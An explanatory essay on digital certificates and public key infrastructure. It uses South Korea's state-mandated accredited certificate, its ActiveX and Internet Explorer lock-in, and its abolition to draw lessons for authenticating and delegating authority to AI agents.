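# What state-mandated digital certificates teach about authenticating AI agents

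## What is a digital certificate, and why would an AI agent need one?

A digital certificate is a signed file in which an issuer states that a given public key belongs to a named person, organisation, machine or agent. The public key is a number that anyone can use to check the owner's signatures. Web browsers check a certificate every time they open a secure page. For about two decades, South Korea required people to hold a personal certificate from a government-accredited issuer for online banking and public services. Governments, standards bodies and companies now propose similar credentials for AI agents, which are programs that act for a person or a company with little supervision. These credentials would let a bank or shop tell which agent it is dealing with and whom the agent works for.

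### Keys and signatures

Certificates use a pair of matching numbers. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. The owner can use the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature came from the holder of the private key. The checker never sees the private key, whereas a password normally has to be sent to the party that checks it.

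In a toy version of RSA, a long-established signature method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The signer's software first condenses the message to a short number, in this case 4. It raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The checker raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the number the message condenses to. A forger who knows only 33 and 3 has to factor 33 into 3 times 11 to work out the private key. That is easy with 33, but real RSA keys commonly run to more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly factored one of that length.

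The signature shows which key made it, but not whose key that is. An impostor can make a pair of keys in a second, send out the public one and claim it is the bank's. Certificates exist to link a public key to its owner.

### A browser checks a bank

The internet's certificate format, X.509, dates from 1988. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) defines the version that the internet uses. Each certificate contains the name of its subject, the subject's public key, the name of the issuer, a serial number, a start date and an end date. The issuer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks identities and signs each whole certificate with its private key. Anyone can check that signature, so the certificate can be sent over an untrusted network and stored on an untrusted machine.

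Suppose a customer opens the site bank.example. The browser and the bank's server then go through roughly these steps:

1. The server sends its certificate, together with the certificate of the intermediate CA that signed it.
2. The browser checks that the bank's certificate contains the name bank.example and that today falls between the two dates.
3. The browser checks the signature on the bank's certificate with the intermediate CA's public key. It checks the signature on the intermediate's certificate with the public key of a root CA, which it already holds.
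4. The server signs some fresh data from this connection with the bank's private key, and the browser checks the result with the public key in the certificate. Without this step anyone could copy the bank's certificate, which is public, and pose as the bank.

The third step is the chain of trust. Software starts with only a small number of CA keys, so it needs a path from one of those keys to the certificate it is checking. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) explains that all parties trust the root CAs implicitly, and trust the intermediate CAs through them.

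The list of root CAs that a browser or operating system trusts is called its root store. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) explains that browser makers keep these lists because users can hardly know which of the many CAs on the web deserve trust. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the conditions for joining Chrome's list, and a CA that breaks the rules can be removed. If a site's certificate doesn't trace back to a CA trusted by Chrome or in the user's own settings, the user may see a warning or an error page. Whoever maintains a root store therefore has a good deal of power over who can run a working website. The CAs on the list have this power too, because the standard allows but does not require limits on the names a CA may certify. Together, the keys, certificates, authorities and rules are called public key infrastructure (PKI).

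These checks show the customer only that the machine at the other end holds the private key for bank.example, not that the bank is solvent or honest.

### Expiry and revocation

A CA vouches for what was true on the day it issued the certificate. After that, the bank may sell its web address, or a thief may take the private key. Certificates expire partly for this reason. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum life of a website's certificate in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. According to its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers and all four browser makers voted in favour, five issuers abstained and nobody voted against. The first cut, to 200 days, applies to certificates issued since 15 March 2026, according to Stanford University IT's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations*.

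If something goes wrong before the end date, the CA can revoke the certificate, which means declaring it invalid early. In the original method, the CA publishes a signed list of the serial numbers it has revoked, and browsers are supposed to fetch a recent copy. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the CA issues a new list once a week, a stolen key may keep working for up to a week after the theft is discovered. The browser can instead ask an online service about each certificate at the moment of use. It then learns of revocations sooner, but it has to trust that service as well.

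Neither method has worked well at the scale of the web. A single page may load material from dozens of addresses, each with its own certificate to look up, and the lookups are slow and sometimes fail. The CA/Browser Forum says that CAs do not always revoke on time, although its rules require revocation within 24 hours in some cases. It calls expiry "incredibly reliable" because the browser only needs the date. Some issuers therefore rely on expiry instead of revocation. Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Features* describes certificates so short-lived that they carry no revocation information.

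### Server certificates and client certificates

In the example, only the bank has proved its identity, using a server certificate. Most sites verify the customer with a password, perhaps with a code from a phone. The customer could instead use a client certificate, signing some data from the bank with a private key. The bank would then check the signature and the certificate. Both kinds of certificate use the same file format, which includes a field listing the permitted uses.

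Client certificates are rare on the open web. Google calls them "uncommon", and Chrome does little more than check that one is well formed and pass it to the site, which applies its own policy. The browser maker decides which issuers of server certificates to trust, but for client certificates that decision falls to the relying party, meaning whoever accepts the credential and acts on it, or to a government that tells the relying party what to accept. South Korea's accredited certificate was a client certificate.

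Server and client uses of certificates are becoming more separate. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) announced that the CA would stop issuing certificates for client use during 2026, because Google wants separate infrastructures for the two. Under Google's current policy, every website certificate that a CA issues from 15 March 2027 under a root in Chrome's store must be for server use only. An agent calling a bank is a client, so the CAs behind today's websites will not be able to serve agents from the same roots, and somebody will have to set up or choose different ones. Let's Encrypt suggests a private CA for many client uses, which is sensible when a company is identifying its own machines to its own systems.

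### What "identity" runs together

Suppose a program asks the bank to pay a plumber 400 euros from a customer's account. The bank needs to know who is calling (authentication), whether this caller may make this payment (authorisation), and who gave the caller that authority and within what limits (delegation). People use "identity" for all three, which causes a lot of confusion about agent credentials.

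An ordinary certificate settles only authentication. Fernández-Fernández (2026) argues in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that authentication and delegation may each be necessary for authorisation but are not sufficient for it. Suppose the customer has told the program to pay household bills, and the bank can verify both the program's key and the customer's grant of authority. The bank then receives a correctly signed request to send 4,000 euros to an account abroad that nobody has paid before. It knows who is asking and on whose behalf, but it should still refuse or at least ring the customer. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) therefore recommends that services check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it holds at that moment, and take account of circumstances such as the time and the network location.

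The web's certificates offer the least precedent for delegation. A bank customer usually acts for herself, but an agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation behind it, and may pass part of the job to a second agent, which may call a third. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes establishing who acts on whose behalf from limiting the authority each agent receives. Under the usual rule, authority may shrink at each step but never grow. In *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found no production-ready standard that would let every service along such a chain trace a request back to the human who started it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that the protocols in use were mostly designed for web applications and human users. The survey notes that the most common of them assumes a single step of delegation and a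 person who is present to consent.

### Why the usual proofs fit an agent badly

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on the problem. Its draft plan, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes AI agents as systems that can make decisions and take action with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. In practice, a language model receives an instruction, fetches any further information it needs, works out a next step and carries it out with a tool, such as a calendar, a code repository or a payment service. It often repeats this process.

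People prove who they are with something they are (a face or fingerprint), something they have (a phone or card) or something they know (a password). Otsuka and colleagues explain why none of these suits an agent. An agent has no body to measure, and its behaviour cannot identify it, because the same prompt may lead to different actions on different runs. Any secret it holds is data that can be copied perfectly, so an operator can start a thousand instances from one file, all with the same secrets and no cryptographic difference between them. A device helps only if someone ties the credential to particular hardware. Many agents also exist for a single task and end before an ordinary login session would expire, so there is often nothing lasting to enrol.

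From this the survey concludes that identity for agents needs to be designed from first principles, which looks too strong for authentication. The bank's website also has no body and may run as many identical copies, yet certificates have identified websites since the 1990s. The survey itself reports that the dominant response among standards bodies is to treat agents like other running software and issue them short-lived certificates or tokens, and that the payments company Block already does this in production. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, takes nearly the opposite view and calls today's identity standards the foundation for agents. The survey's case is stronger on delegation, and on the problem that the bank can't learn from a valid credential what the agent will do next.

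Agents differ from people, though, in how they can replace a lost key. A customer can go to a branch and prove her identity with her passport and her face. An agent has no equivalent, so whoever reissues its credential has to go back to the principal. This is why nearly all of this literature emphasizes tying the agent's key to a person or a company.

Most organisations do not yet give agents an identity of their own. According to industry figures in the Otsuka survey, only 21.9% do, while 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are in effect long passwords for programs. Others let the agent use an employee's login. The NIST post criticises both practices. Anyone who obtains an API key can use it, and such keys turn up in configuration files and logs. When an agent logs in with its user's password, the bank cannot tell the two apart, so if a payment is disputed, the records cannot show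 which actions were the customer's and which were the agent's.

Giving the agent its own certificate and private key would solve much of this. The bank's records would list the agent separately from the customer. An eavesdropper would capture only a signature on data that won't be used again, although a thief who copied the private key could still pose as the agent. Since expiry is more dependable than revocation, an agent that runs for ten minutes could have a certificate that expires soon afterward.

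There is also a legal argument for certificates. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility by identifying which key signed an action and who delegated authority to that key, and following the chain back to a human principal. A court would then never have to decide whether the agent that made a purchase is "the same" agent as the one running today, a question with no good answer for software that anyone can copy. The proposal depends heavily on people keeping their keys safe.

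A company that authenticates only its own agents needs little agreement with outsiders, because it issues the certificates, its own systems accept them, and it can revoke them at any time. Booth and colleagues limit their project to that setting and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. But the bank and the customer's agent have no prior relationship, just as the bank and the browser had none. For them to check each other, somebody has to issue credentials that many parties accept, and somebody has to keep the list of acceptable issuers. On the web, browser makers took charge of the list. In South Korea the state did, and it also required people to use the certificates. Both systems have run long enough to have had successes, break-ins and expensive habits that were hard to drop. The question for designers of agent credentials is how much security those certificates provided,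 what they cost, and how far either finding applies to software that can be copied at will and always acts for someone else.

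## How did South Korea's accredited certificate work?

South Korea designed its certificate system in the late 1990s, when US export rules limited encryption in browsers distributed outside the United States to 40-bit keys, and later 56-bit keys, which were too short to protect a bank transfer properly. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) describes the Korean system as a by-product of those rules.

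In this kind of encryption, unlike in signatures, both sides use the same secret key. Anyone who records the traffic can try keys one by one until the message becomes readable. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a computer testing a billion a second can get through in less than 20 minutes. A 56-bit key would take the same computer a little over two years, or a thousand such computers less than a day. A 128-bit key would take the thousand computers about ten billion billion years.

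In 1998 a Korean government agency developed SEED, a cipher with a 128-bit key. It was strong enough for banking, but no standard browser supported it, so banks had to give their customers a plug-in, an extra program that runs inside the browser.

The gap in encryption soon closed. According to Park (2023), in *The Pitfalls of the Certificate-Based User Authentication Scheme on Korean Public Websites*, Microsoft added 128-bit encryption to its browser in 1997 and released it worldwide in 2000. But by the end of 2000, 20 Korean banks were already running online services on the national system. The system also gave them the customer's signature on each payment, as evidence in case she later denied ordering it. Encryption alone does not provide this, and Kim and colleagues note that banks in other countries rarely had it.

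### What the law gave to an accredited signature

Under the *Digital Signature Act* (1999), a signature made with an accredited certificate counted as a signature or seal wherever another law required one on paper. Courts also had to presume that the signature was the named person's and that nobody had changed the document since, so a person who denied signing had to produce evidence against the presumption.

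The minister of information and communication decided who could issue these certificates. The original *전자서명법* (1999) and its implementing decree required private applicants to have at least 12 qualified operating staff, 8 billion won in capital and secure facilities. Each accredited CA then had to have its own public key certified by the Korea Information Security Center, a state body whose successor is the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA). The chain of trust therefore ended at a government root, and browser makers had no say in which issuers Korean banks accepted.

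By June 2002 the ministry had accredited six authorities: the banks' clearing institute, the stock market's computing company, a trade-data network, the national computing agency and two certification companies. Park writes that they hardly competed, because each dominated its own sector, with the clearing institute issuing certificates for banking and the stock market's company issuing them for share trading.

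The Act also barred certification authorities from turning applicants away without good reason and required them to let anyone check online whether a certificate was still valid. They had to keep their records for ten years after a certificate lapsed. They also had to pay for damage they caused, unless the cause was outside their control or the user was at fault. Anyone who misused another person's private key, or obtained a certificate in another person's name, faced up to three years in prison.

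Korea's 1999 law made some provision for delegation, which is particularly relevant to AI agents. If the holder had authority to act for a third party, the certificate had to include the details. In practice, people often delegated more crudely. Park reports that some users who found the procedure overwhelming had relatives or friends obtain certificates and carry out transactions for them, which was illegal.

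### How exclusive was it?

Keechang Kim, a law professor at Korea University and a prominent critic of the system, argues in an article for Standards University that no other electronic signature, however secure, could meet a legal requirement for a signature. This is broadly right where a statute required a signature, but the law was looser elsewhere. A December 2001 amendment gave other digital signatures whatever effect the parties agreed on. Blythe, writing in the *Houston Journal of International Law*, notes that a companion law from 1999, the Framework Act on Electronic Commerce, recognised several forms of electronic signature. A company and its customer could therefore agree to use another method, but they would not get the automatic legal standing or the presumption.

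The UN General Assembly took a different approach in its *Model Law on Electronic Signatures* (2002), a template for national legislation drafted by the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL. An electronic signature meets a legal requirement if it is reliable enough for its purpose. It counts as reliable if it is linked only to the signer, if only the signer controlled the means of making it, and if later changes to the signature are detectable. Where the law requires a signature in order to protect the text, changes to the text must be detectable too. A person can also prove reliability in some other way. The issuer's location doesn't matter, so a foreign certificate of equivalent reliability has the same effect as a domestic one. A Korean accredited signature could pass this test, and so could signatures made with other technologies, including ones invented later.

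The European Parliament's *Directive 1999/93/EC* (1999) gave electronic signatures two levels of legal effect. It warned that divergent national rules on recognition and accreditation could become a barrier to electronic commerce. Signatures that met its highest standard had the same legal force as handwritten ones. Courts could not reject other signatures solely because they were electronic or lacked a certificate from an accredited issuer. If a tenant typed her name under an emailed agreement, a court in the EU had to consider the email as evidence and decide how much it proved. In Korea, if a statute required a signature on that agreement, the typed name had no such standing unless the parties had agreed to give it one.

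Korea's legislators passed the Act in February 1999, ten months before the directive and almost three years before the General Assembly adopted the model law, so Keechang Kim is a little unfair to them in treating the law as an anomaly that conflicts with the model law. UNCITRAL's *Possible future work on electronic commerce* (2007) also lists Argentina, India, Japan and Malaysia among the countries whose laws, like Korea's, recognised only signatures made within a PKI. The commission's staff warned that such laws may shut out better technologies, although they added that PKI had matured enough by 2007 to ease some of the concern. Korea differed from these countries because its financial supervisors went on to make the certificate compulsory.

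### How the certificate became compulsory

The pressure to use accredited certificates came from the Financial Supervisory Service, the agency that inspects banks. The Act's rules on signatures didn't require bank customers to have one. Banking with certificates was already popular when the pressure began. By mid-2002, banks had issued about 10 million private certificates, compared with about 2 million accredited ones. A customer with accounts at several banks might need several certificates.

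The Financial Supervisory Service (금융감독원) planned to replace the private certificates with accredited ones throughout the financial sector (*금융분야 공인전자서명 사용 확대 방안*, 2002). Banks were to stop issuing private certificates on 1 September 2002 and to accept only accredited ones after May 2003. Brokers and online insurers were to follow from January 2003. The agency expected the change to make transactions safer, give customers legal protection, and let them use one certificate for banks, brokers and government offices. It also wanted to help the government, which was about to open online services that people would need certificates to use.

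The plan described its dates as recommendations. According to Park, the agency made the accredited certificate mandatory in 2006 by revising its regulation on electronic finance. The revised regulation took effect on 1 January 2007. The FSC's *Regulation on Supervision of Electronic Financial Transactions Taking Effect January 1, 2007* (2007), an official summary by the country's financial regulator, lists exceptions for trivial amounts and for cases where the authentication software could not technically be used. Online transactions also needed a one-time code, with a few exceptions. The government lifted the certificate requirement in 2015 and abolished accredited status in 2020.

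### Getting and storing a certificate

A customer who wanted to send 500,000 won to her landlord in 2008 would first need a certificate. Originally, customers had to show an identity card at a bank branch, receive a code, and use it at home to download the certificate. From July 2006, customers whose identity a bank had already verified could get the certificate entirely online. They entered their account details and password, their resident registration number, and either a code from the bank or at least two facts that only they were supposed to know. A thief who had collected the same details could therefore apply in a customer's name. Customers had to renew the certificate every year.

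The result was two small files on her computer. One, signCert.der, was the certificate, and the other, signPri.key, contained her encrypted private key. Both had to be in a folder called NPKI, short for national public key infrastructure, which she was not allowed to rename or move. The folder was inside Program Files on Windows XP and inside the user's account folder on later versions. The fixed location presumably let any bank's software find the files easily.

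The certificate holder unlocked the private key by typing a password, which the software converted into an encryption key. A 2004 government specification used the SEED cipher for this encryption too, and a 2007 revision added a second cipher. The encryption key came from the password alone, so anyone who had the file and guessed the password could unlock the private key. The CA could not keep a copy of the private key unless the holder asked it to.

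Since the certificate was just a folder, its owner could copy it to a USB stick and bank from another computer. Park points out that anyone else with access to the folder could copy it just as easily. The bank could not tell a copy from the original, and an AI agent's key has the same problem.

### Making the transfer

Details varied from bank to bank, but a transfer went roughly like this:

1. The customer opens the bank's site in Internet Explorer. The site checks whether her computer has the required software and, if anything is missing, sends her to a download page. One plug-in handles encryption and signatures. The others are an antivirus program, a firewall and a program that encrypts what she types.
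2. The plug-in and the bank set up an encrypted connection. The plug-in chooses a fresh secret key for the session and encrypts it with the bank's public key, so that only the bank can read it. Both sides then encrypt their messages with SEED.
3. She logs in, either with a username and password or with her certificate. In the second case she types the certificate password and the plug-in signs the login request with her private key.
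4. She enters the landlord's account number and the amount. The bank asks for a code from her security card, a printed card with 30 or 35 four-digit numbers. It might want the first two digits of number 7 and the last two of number 22. Some customers have a small device that produces one-time codes instead.
5. She types her certificate password, often by clicking on an on-screen keyboard whose keys change places. The plug-in unlocks the private key and signs the record of the transaction, including the payee and the amount.
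6. The bank checks the signature and her certificate, which must come from an accredited CA. It then makes the payment and can keep the signed record.

Five wrong entries in a row locked the account. Kim and colleagues compared this procedure with those of two British banks and one American bank. The foreign banks left encryption to the browser and made antivirus software and firewalls optional. Only one of the three had customers sign transactions, which they did with a hardware device the bank gave them.

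The code in step 4 shows that the person at the keyboard has the card, or at least the right numbers from it, but it does not depend on who is receiving the money. The signature in step 5 covers the payee and the amount, so the bank would notice if anyone reused it for another payment or changed the amount afterwards.

Signing the transaction gave some protection against intruders, because an intruder who had only the login and the security card could not produce the signature. How much protection it gave depended on how hard it was to steal the two files and the password. *공인인증서와 전자금융 거래의 안전*, a law article on certificates and the safety of electronic finance, goes slightly too far in arguing that signing was no defence against intruders and only provided evidence for later disputes.

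### Adoption and benefits

Accredited certificates were very widely used. According to Park, their number grew from 30,000 in 2000 to 11 million in 2005, 24 million in 2010 and 34 million in 2015. By 2016 there were over 35 million, in a country of about 50 million people. Keechang Kim, a critic of the system, knew of no other country where so many users had their own certificates. Kim and colleagues report that Koreans had 57 million online banking accounts in September 2009, since some people had several, and made 29 million transactions on an average day, moving about 30 trillion won (26 billion US dollars).

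It is hard to say how much of this was due to the certificate. Park credits the uniform technology with helping online services to spread early. Banks and ministries going online did not have to invent their own ways of identifying people, and customers who had learned the procedure once could use it elsewhere. But the country was also building broadband quickly at the same time, and the share of people using the internet rose from 7% in 1998 to 81% in 2008.

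Share trading went online before the accredited certificate arrived. The Ministry of Finance and Economy (재정경제부) reported in *전자금융거래법 제정안 입법예고*, its notice of a draft law on electronic finance, that the online share of stock trading grew from 25.4% in 1999 to 66.6% in 2001. According to the Financial Supervisory Service, only four brokers used accredited signatures for online trading in mid-2002, so Koreans were willing to trade shares online without them. Banking was also online before the accredited certificate, with 10 million private certificates.

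Later figures also suggest that the rule spread the certificate more than it spread online banking. *새로운 전자금융거래법에서의 전자금융사고 대응 방안에 대한 연구*, a study of how financial firms should respond to fraud, reports 15.9 million personal accredited certificates at the end of 2007, about two and a half times as many as in 2004. The number of people registered for online banking grew by about half over the same period. Some of the difference may come from people who needed certificates for government services or shopping. Still, the rule probably did more to standardise Koreans' growing habit of banking online than to create it.

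Standardising certificates made them more widely useful. Before 2002, a private certificate was useful mainly at the bank that had issued it. With the accredited certificate, a broker or government office could identify a person it had never dealt with by relying on a bank clerk's earlier check. Besides a law, this required the certification authorities to agree on technical standards and accept each other's certificates. Keechang Kim concedes that a certificate from any of them eventually worked at most sites without much difficulty, if the user had a supported browser or mobile app.

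KISA's *인증서를 통한 본인확인서비스 이용방법* (2023), a guide to the accredited certificate's renamed successor, describes two versions. The free one covers ordinary banking, insurance and card payments. People who also want to trade shares and use government services with the same certificate have to pay for the general-purpose version.

The signed records were the other lasting benefit. When a customer pays with only a password, the evidence of what she ordered is the bank's own log, and she has to trust that it is correct. A signed record is better evidence for both sides. The bank cannot raise the amount afterwards without invalidating the signature, and the customer cannot easily claim that she ordered a smaller payment. But the signature proves only that someone used her private key. The law presumed that she was the one who used it, so if a thief had copied her NPKI folder and learned her password,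 she had to show it.

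## Why did the certificate tie the country to one browser for so long?

Korean banks delivered most of their encryption and signing software as ActiveX controls, small programs that run on Microsoft Windows and, in practice, only in Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. Anyone who wanted to bank online therefore needed both. By September 2009, about 99% of Korean computers ran Windows and a similar share of internet users used Internet Explorer, according to *Korea Paying Price for Microsoft Monoculture* (Kim Tong-hyung, Korea Times, 2009). By then, browsers worldwide had offered strong encryption without a plug-in for about nine years.

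### What an ActiveX control does

Microsoft introduced ActiveX in 1996 to let web pages do things that browsers could not. A page named the control, a small program, that it needed. If the computer didn't have it, Internet Explorer offered to download it and showed the name of the company that had signed it. Once the user agreed, the control ran much like any other Windows program and could read or change her files. Java applets, another kind of small program for web pages, normally had no such access. The main safeguard in ActiveX was the user's decision, and the signature she relied on showed who had made the control but not whether it was safe.

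Korean banks used ActiveX controls to get around three limits. An ordinary web page could not use the SEED cipher or open the key file in the NPKI folder, and browsers had no standard way for a page to ask a visitor to sign a payment.

At first, users could add SEED to either Internet Explorer, through ActiveX, or Netscape, its main rival, through Netscape's own plug-in format. After Netscape lost the browser market, Kim Tong-hyung reports, ActiveX was the only way left to make encrypted transactions online.

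### How the loop closed

Suppose a bank has two million online customers and 1% of them would prefer Firefox. To serve those 20,000 people, the bank would have to commission a second set of plug-ins, test them, and revise them whenever Firefox changes. Most of the 20,000 can find a Windows computer somewhere, so the bank would gain very few customers for its money, and it builds only for Internet Explorer.

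Customers of a bank that supported only Internet Explorer had a good reason to keep using it, whatever they thought of it. Mac owners bought copies of Windows so that they could bank and shop. Because nearly every visitor used Internet Explorer, web developers tested their pages only in that browser, even pages that had nothing to do with payments. Some sites turned away visitors who used other browsers, with a message that the site was "customized to Internet Explorer". Few people would switch to a browser that failed on so many Korean sites, so the next bank to consider supporting Firefox found even less demand for it.

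Park compares Internet Explorer's share of desktop browsing in the two countries:

| Year | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | over 99% | 91% |
| 2008 | over 99% | 73% |
| 2010 | 94% | 52% |
| 2015 | 68% | 28% |
| 2020 | 13% | 6% |

The figures up to 2008 come from different measurement companies than the later ones, which may explain part of the Korean drop between 2008 and 2010. But the gap between the countries is far too large to be explained by the change of method. Americans also used Internet Explorer almost exclusively in 2004, but they could switch when Firefox and Chrome came along.

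Korean sites also came to use plug-ins for viewing PDF files, uploading documents, playing video and printing, according to Park. A typical site required about five, and two sites might require different versions of the same plug-in, so users had to remove one before installing the other. Channy Yun, who led the Korean Firefox community, told Kim Tong-hyung that the country could have solved the problem in 2002 or 2003, when it concerned only certificates. Companies then responded to each new security problem by adding another ActiveX control, Yun said, until "we don't know where to start".

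The loop also kept Koreans on old versions of Internet Explorer, because companies were reluctant to retest and rewrite their controls for each new release. In August 2009, Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, had less than 25% of the world market but close to 60% of the Korean market. Victor Ching, an entrepreneur in Korea, said supporting it added about 20% to his site's development time. When Microsoft released Windows Vista, controls at banks and shops stopped working properly. Microsoft wanted to phase out ActiveX because of its security problems, and Korean users dreaded each step toward that.

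### Why it outlasted the weak browsers

By the end of 2000, browsers' own encryption had removed the need for SEED, the original reason for the plug-ins. Banks still needed a plug-in because browsers could not sign a payment with the customer's key. If the authorities had dropped the signature requirement then, banks could have used the browser's encryption with a password and a one-time code, as many foreign banks did. Instead, the Financial Supervisory Service made the accredited certificate compulsory years later.

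By then a lot of money depended on the arrangement, because banks had paid for their systems and software vendors sold the plug-ins. The certification authorities hardly competed, so they had little reason to improve a service that customers could not refuse. The *Korea Times* editorial *New digital certificates* (2020) attributes the long delay to interests that had grown up around this monopoly. It also says the system helped online banking and government services spread, which made it harder to argue that the system had failed.

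Officials had further reasons to be content. The United Nations ranked South Korea first for electronic government from 2010 to 2014, and by 2020 surveys found that 98% of users were satisfied with the government's online services. But those surveys covered only people who used the services. Park reports that 30% to 50% of non-users gave complicated authentication as a main reason for not using them.

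Customers bore many of the losses from fraud, which may have weakened the banks' incentive to change. In the Standards University article, Keechang Kim describes thousands of successful phishing attacks a year, in which criminals trick people into revealing the details needed to get a certificate reissued online. He writes that the courts let banks blame the loss on the customer's "gross negligence". He considers the banks more negligent, since they knowingly kept a method with a well-documented weakness. He reads a Supreme Court judgment of 29 March 2018 (2017Da257395) as meaning that a thief who obtains a certificate by fraud can open new accounts with any financial company and borrow money in the victim's name.

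This evidence is limited because Keechang Kim campaigned against the system for years and does not say how often customers lost such cases. Park makes a similar point about liability but takes it from Kim's earlier work, so it is not an independent finding. The 2018 judgment also came too late to explain what banks did in the 2000s. Still, a bank that can pass on the cost of a stolen certificate has less reason to pay for something safer.

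Keechang Kim thinks the wording of the law influenced the judges. He argues that when a statute describes a technology as secure or reliable, courts defer to the description and do not examine how the technology fails in practice. Park sees a similar effect on the public. The word "accredited" suggested to people that the government guaranteed the certificate's safety, and they put up with the procedure because they believed it made payments secure.

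### The statute or its administration?

Keechang Kim and Park largely agree about the damage but disagree about its cause. Kim blames the 1999 Act for giving full legal effect to only one kind of signature. Without that backing, he argues, companies would have recognised the certificate's weaknesses much sooner and moved to something better. His example is FIDO, an industry standard begun in 2013, which gives a user a different key for each website. Each key works only on its own site, so phishing for it is pointless, whereas a stolen Korean certificate worked almost everywhere.

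Park argues that neither the Act nor the guidelines under it required plug-ins, and blames the bodies that carried out the law. A decree under the Act required the certification authorities to supply subscribers with the software they needed. They did not, and each website handed out whatever its own vendor had written. The Financial Supervisory Service did not properly check the quality of those programs or make the authorities do their job.

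Park explains the browser lock-in better. Several other countries had laws that recognised only certificate-based signatures, yet Kim Tong-hyung describes Korea's dependence on ActiveX as unique. If the authorities had published one well-tested program for each major browser and operating system, Koreans could have had the same exclusive certificate and a choice of browsers. FIDO is also a weak example for the early years, because it was created 14 years after the Act.

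Channy Yun put more of the blame on the banks. He pointed out in 2009 that the rules already allowed exceptions and that companies were accepting payments by mobile phone without certificates. He thought the banks had the technology to offer alternatives but were unwilling to take more responsibility for security. This fits the liability argument well, although by then a bank that dropped the certificate for ordinary web transfers would have had to persuade its regulator that an exception applied.

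### How the arrangement came apart

The first campaigners tried to show banks there was demand. In 2003 a campaign called Free Bank asked people to promise deposits to any bank that would serve customers without Windows or Internet Explorer. About 2,200 people pledged 16 billion won, but no bank accepted at the time. Shinhan Bank later wrote a program for Macs that worked outside the browser.

In 2007 Open Web, a group that Keechang Kim founded, sued the clearing institute that issued banking certificates, relying on the Act's rule against turning subscribers away without good reason. It lost in the Supreme Court in 2009. According to Park, the court held that the institute could lawfully refuse to serve Firefox users because they made up less than 1% of users. This reasoning was circular, since one reason so few Koreans used Firefox was that they could not bank with it.

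From 2009, government guidelines also said that public websites were supposed to work in at least three browsers. A government survey in 2012 found that 84% of 200 major public and private sites still used ActiveX.

Smartphones put more pressure on the banks than the guidelines had. Apple's iPhone went on sale in Korea in late 2009, and neither it nor Android phones could run ActiveX. Banks suddenly had many customers, including well-off ones, using devices that could not run their plug-ins. In 2010 the regulator revised its rules to allow other methods of authentication. That July Woori Bank opened an online service that worked across browsers and operating systems, and two more large banks followed in early 2011. Smartphones weakened the tie to Internet Explorer much more than the tie to the accredited certificate, because banks also wrote phone apps that used the certificate, and customers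 copied theirs onto their phones.

South Korea dropped the compulsory certificate after foreign shoppers' trouble with it became a political issue. In 2014 many Chinese fans of the television drama *My Love from the Star* wanted to buy the coat worn by its heroine, Cheon Song-yi, but gave up when Korean shopping sites asked them for a certificate and ActiveX. That year legislators amended the law on electronic finance to forbid the authorities from forcing companies to use a particular technology. In 2015 the regulator removed the certificate requirement from its own rules.

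In 2015, Microsoft released its new browser, Edge, without support for ActiveX, and Google removed an older plug-in format from Chrome. Many government offices responded by turning their ActiveX controls into ordinary programs for users to download, but kept the rest of the procedure. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017) found that much online commerce and many government services still required software that its makers no longer supported.

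Soon afterwards, changes to browsers exposed another problem with building a separate system. Korean sites had encrypted sensitive data inside their plug-ins, so the browser could not detect the encryption. Firefox in 2017 and Chrome in 2018 began to label pages without standard encryption "Not Secure", and many Korean public sites got the label. The interior ministry had been issuing its own website certificates since 2015, but it was not recognized as a trusted CA and stopped in 2019. Park notes that none of the six Korean authorities was on the browsers' lists of trusted CAs either. Public bodies had to buy certificates from foreign companies, and even KISA, which ran the national root, got its website's certificate from the American company DigiCert.

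The number of certificates rose by over a third after the financial requirement ended in 2015, reaching 47 million in 2020 by Park's figures. Bu (2020), in *Public Certification Certificates Abolished After 21 Years*, explains that the accredited certificate still had a higher legal status than its competitors, so major public institutions tended not to adopt anything else. Most government websites still required one for documents such as a copy of a resident registration. This is good evidence for Keechang Kim's view of the statute, because the certificate's legal privilege kept it in use after the financial requirement ended.

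The National Assembly voted to abolish the certificate's privileged status on 20 May 2020, and the change took effect that December. Rival services were already growing. PASS, an app run by the three mobile carriers, went from 1.08 million certificates in April 2019 to 10.2 million in January 2020, and the payment company KakaoPay had more than 10 million subscribers to its own service. Both let people sign with a short PIN or a fingerprint. Separately, the government began clearing plug-ins from public websites in 2018 and, by its own count, had removed 99% of them by early 2021.

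### What Koreans still have to install

Banks largely replaced ActiveX with programs that run in the background. Each one starts when the computer does and works like a small web server that only that computer can reach. When a customer opens her bank's page in Chrome or any other supported browser, the page sends a request to the program, which scans for viruses, protects what she types or signs the payment, and then replies. The bank no longer depends on one browser, but the customer still has to install software with wide access to her computer.

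In *South Korea's online security dead end* (2023), the security researcher Wladimir Palant describes an application that had moved from a browser extension to a local web server several years earlier. Some banks still distributed the old version, while others expected the new one. Customers could have the program installed and still get a message on their bank's site that it was missing.

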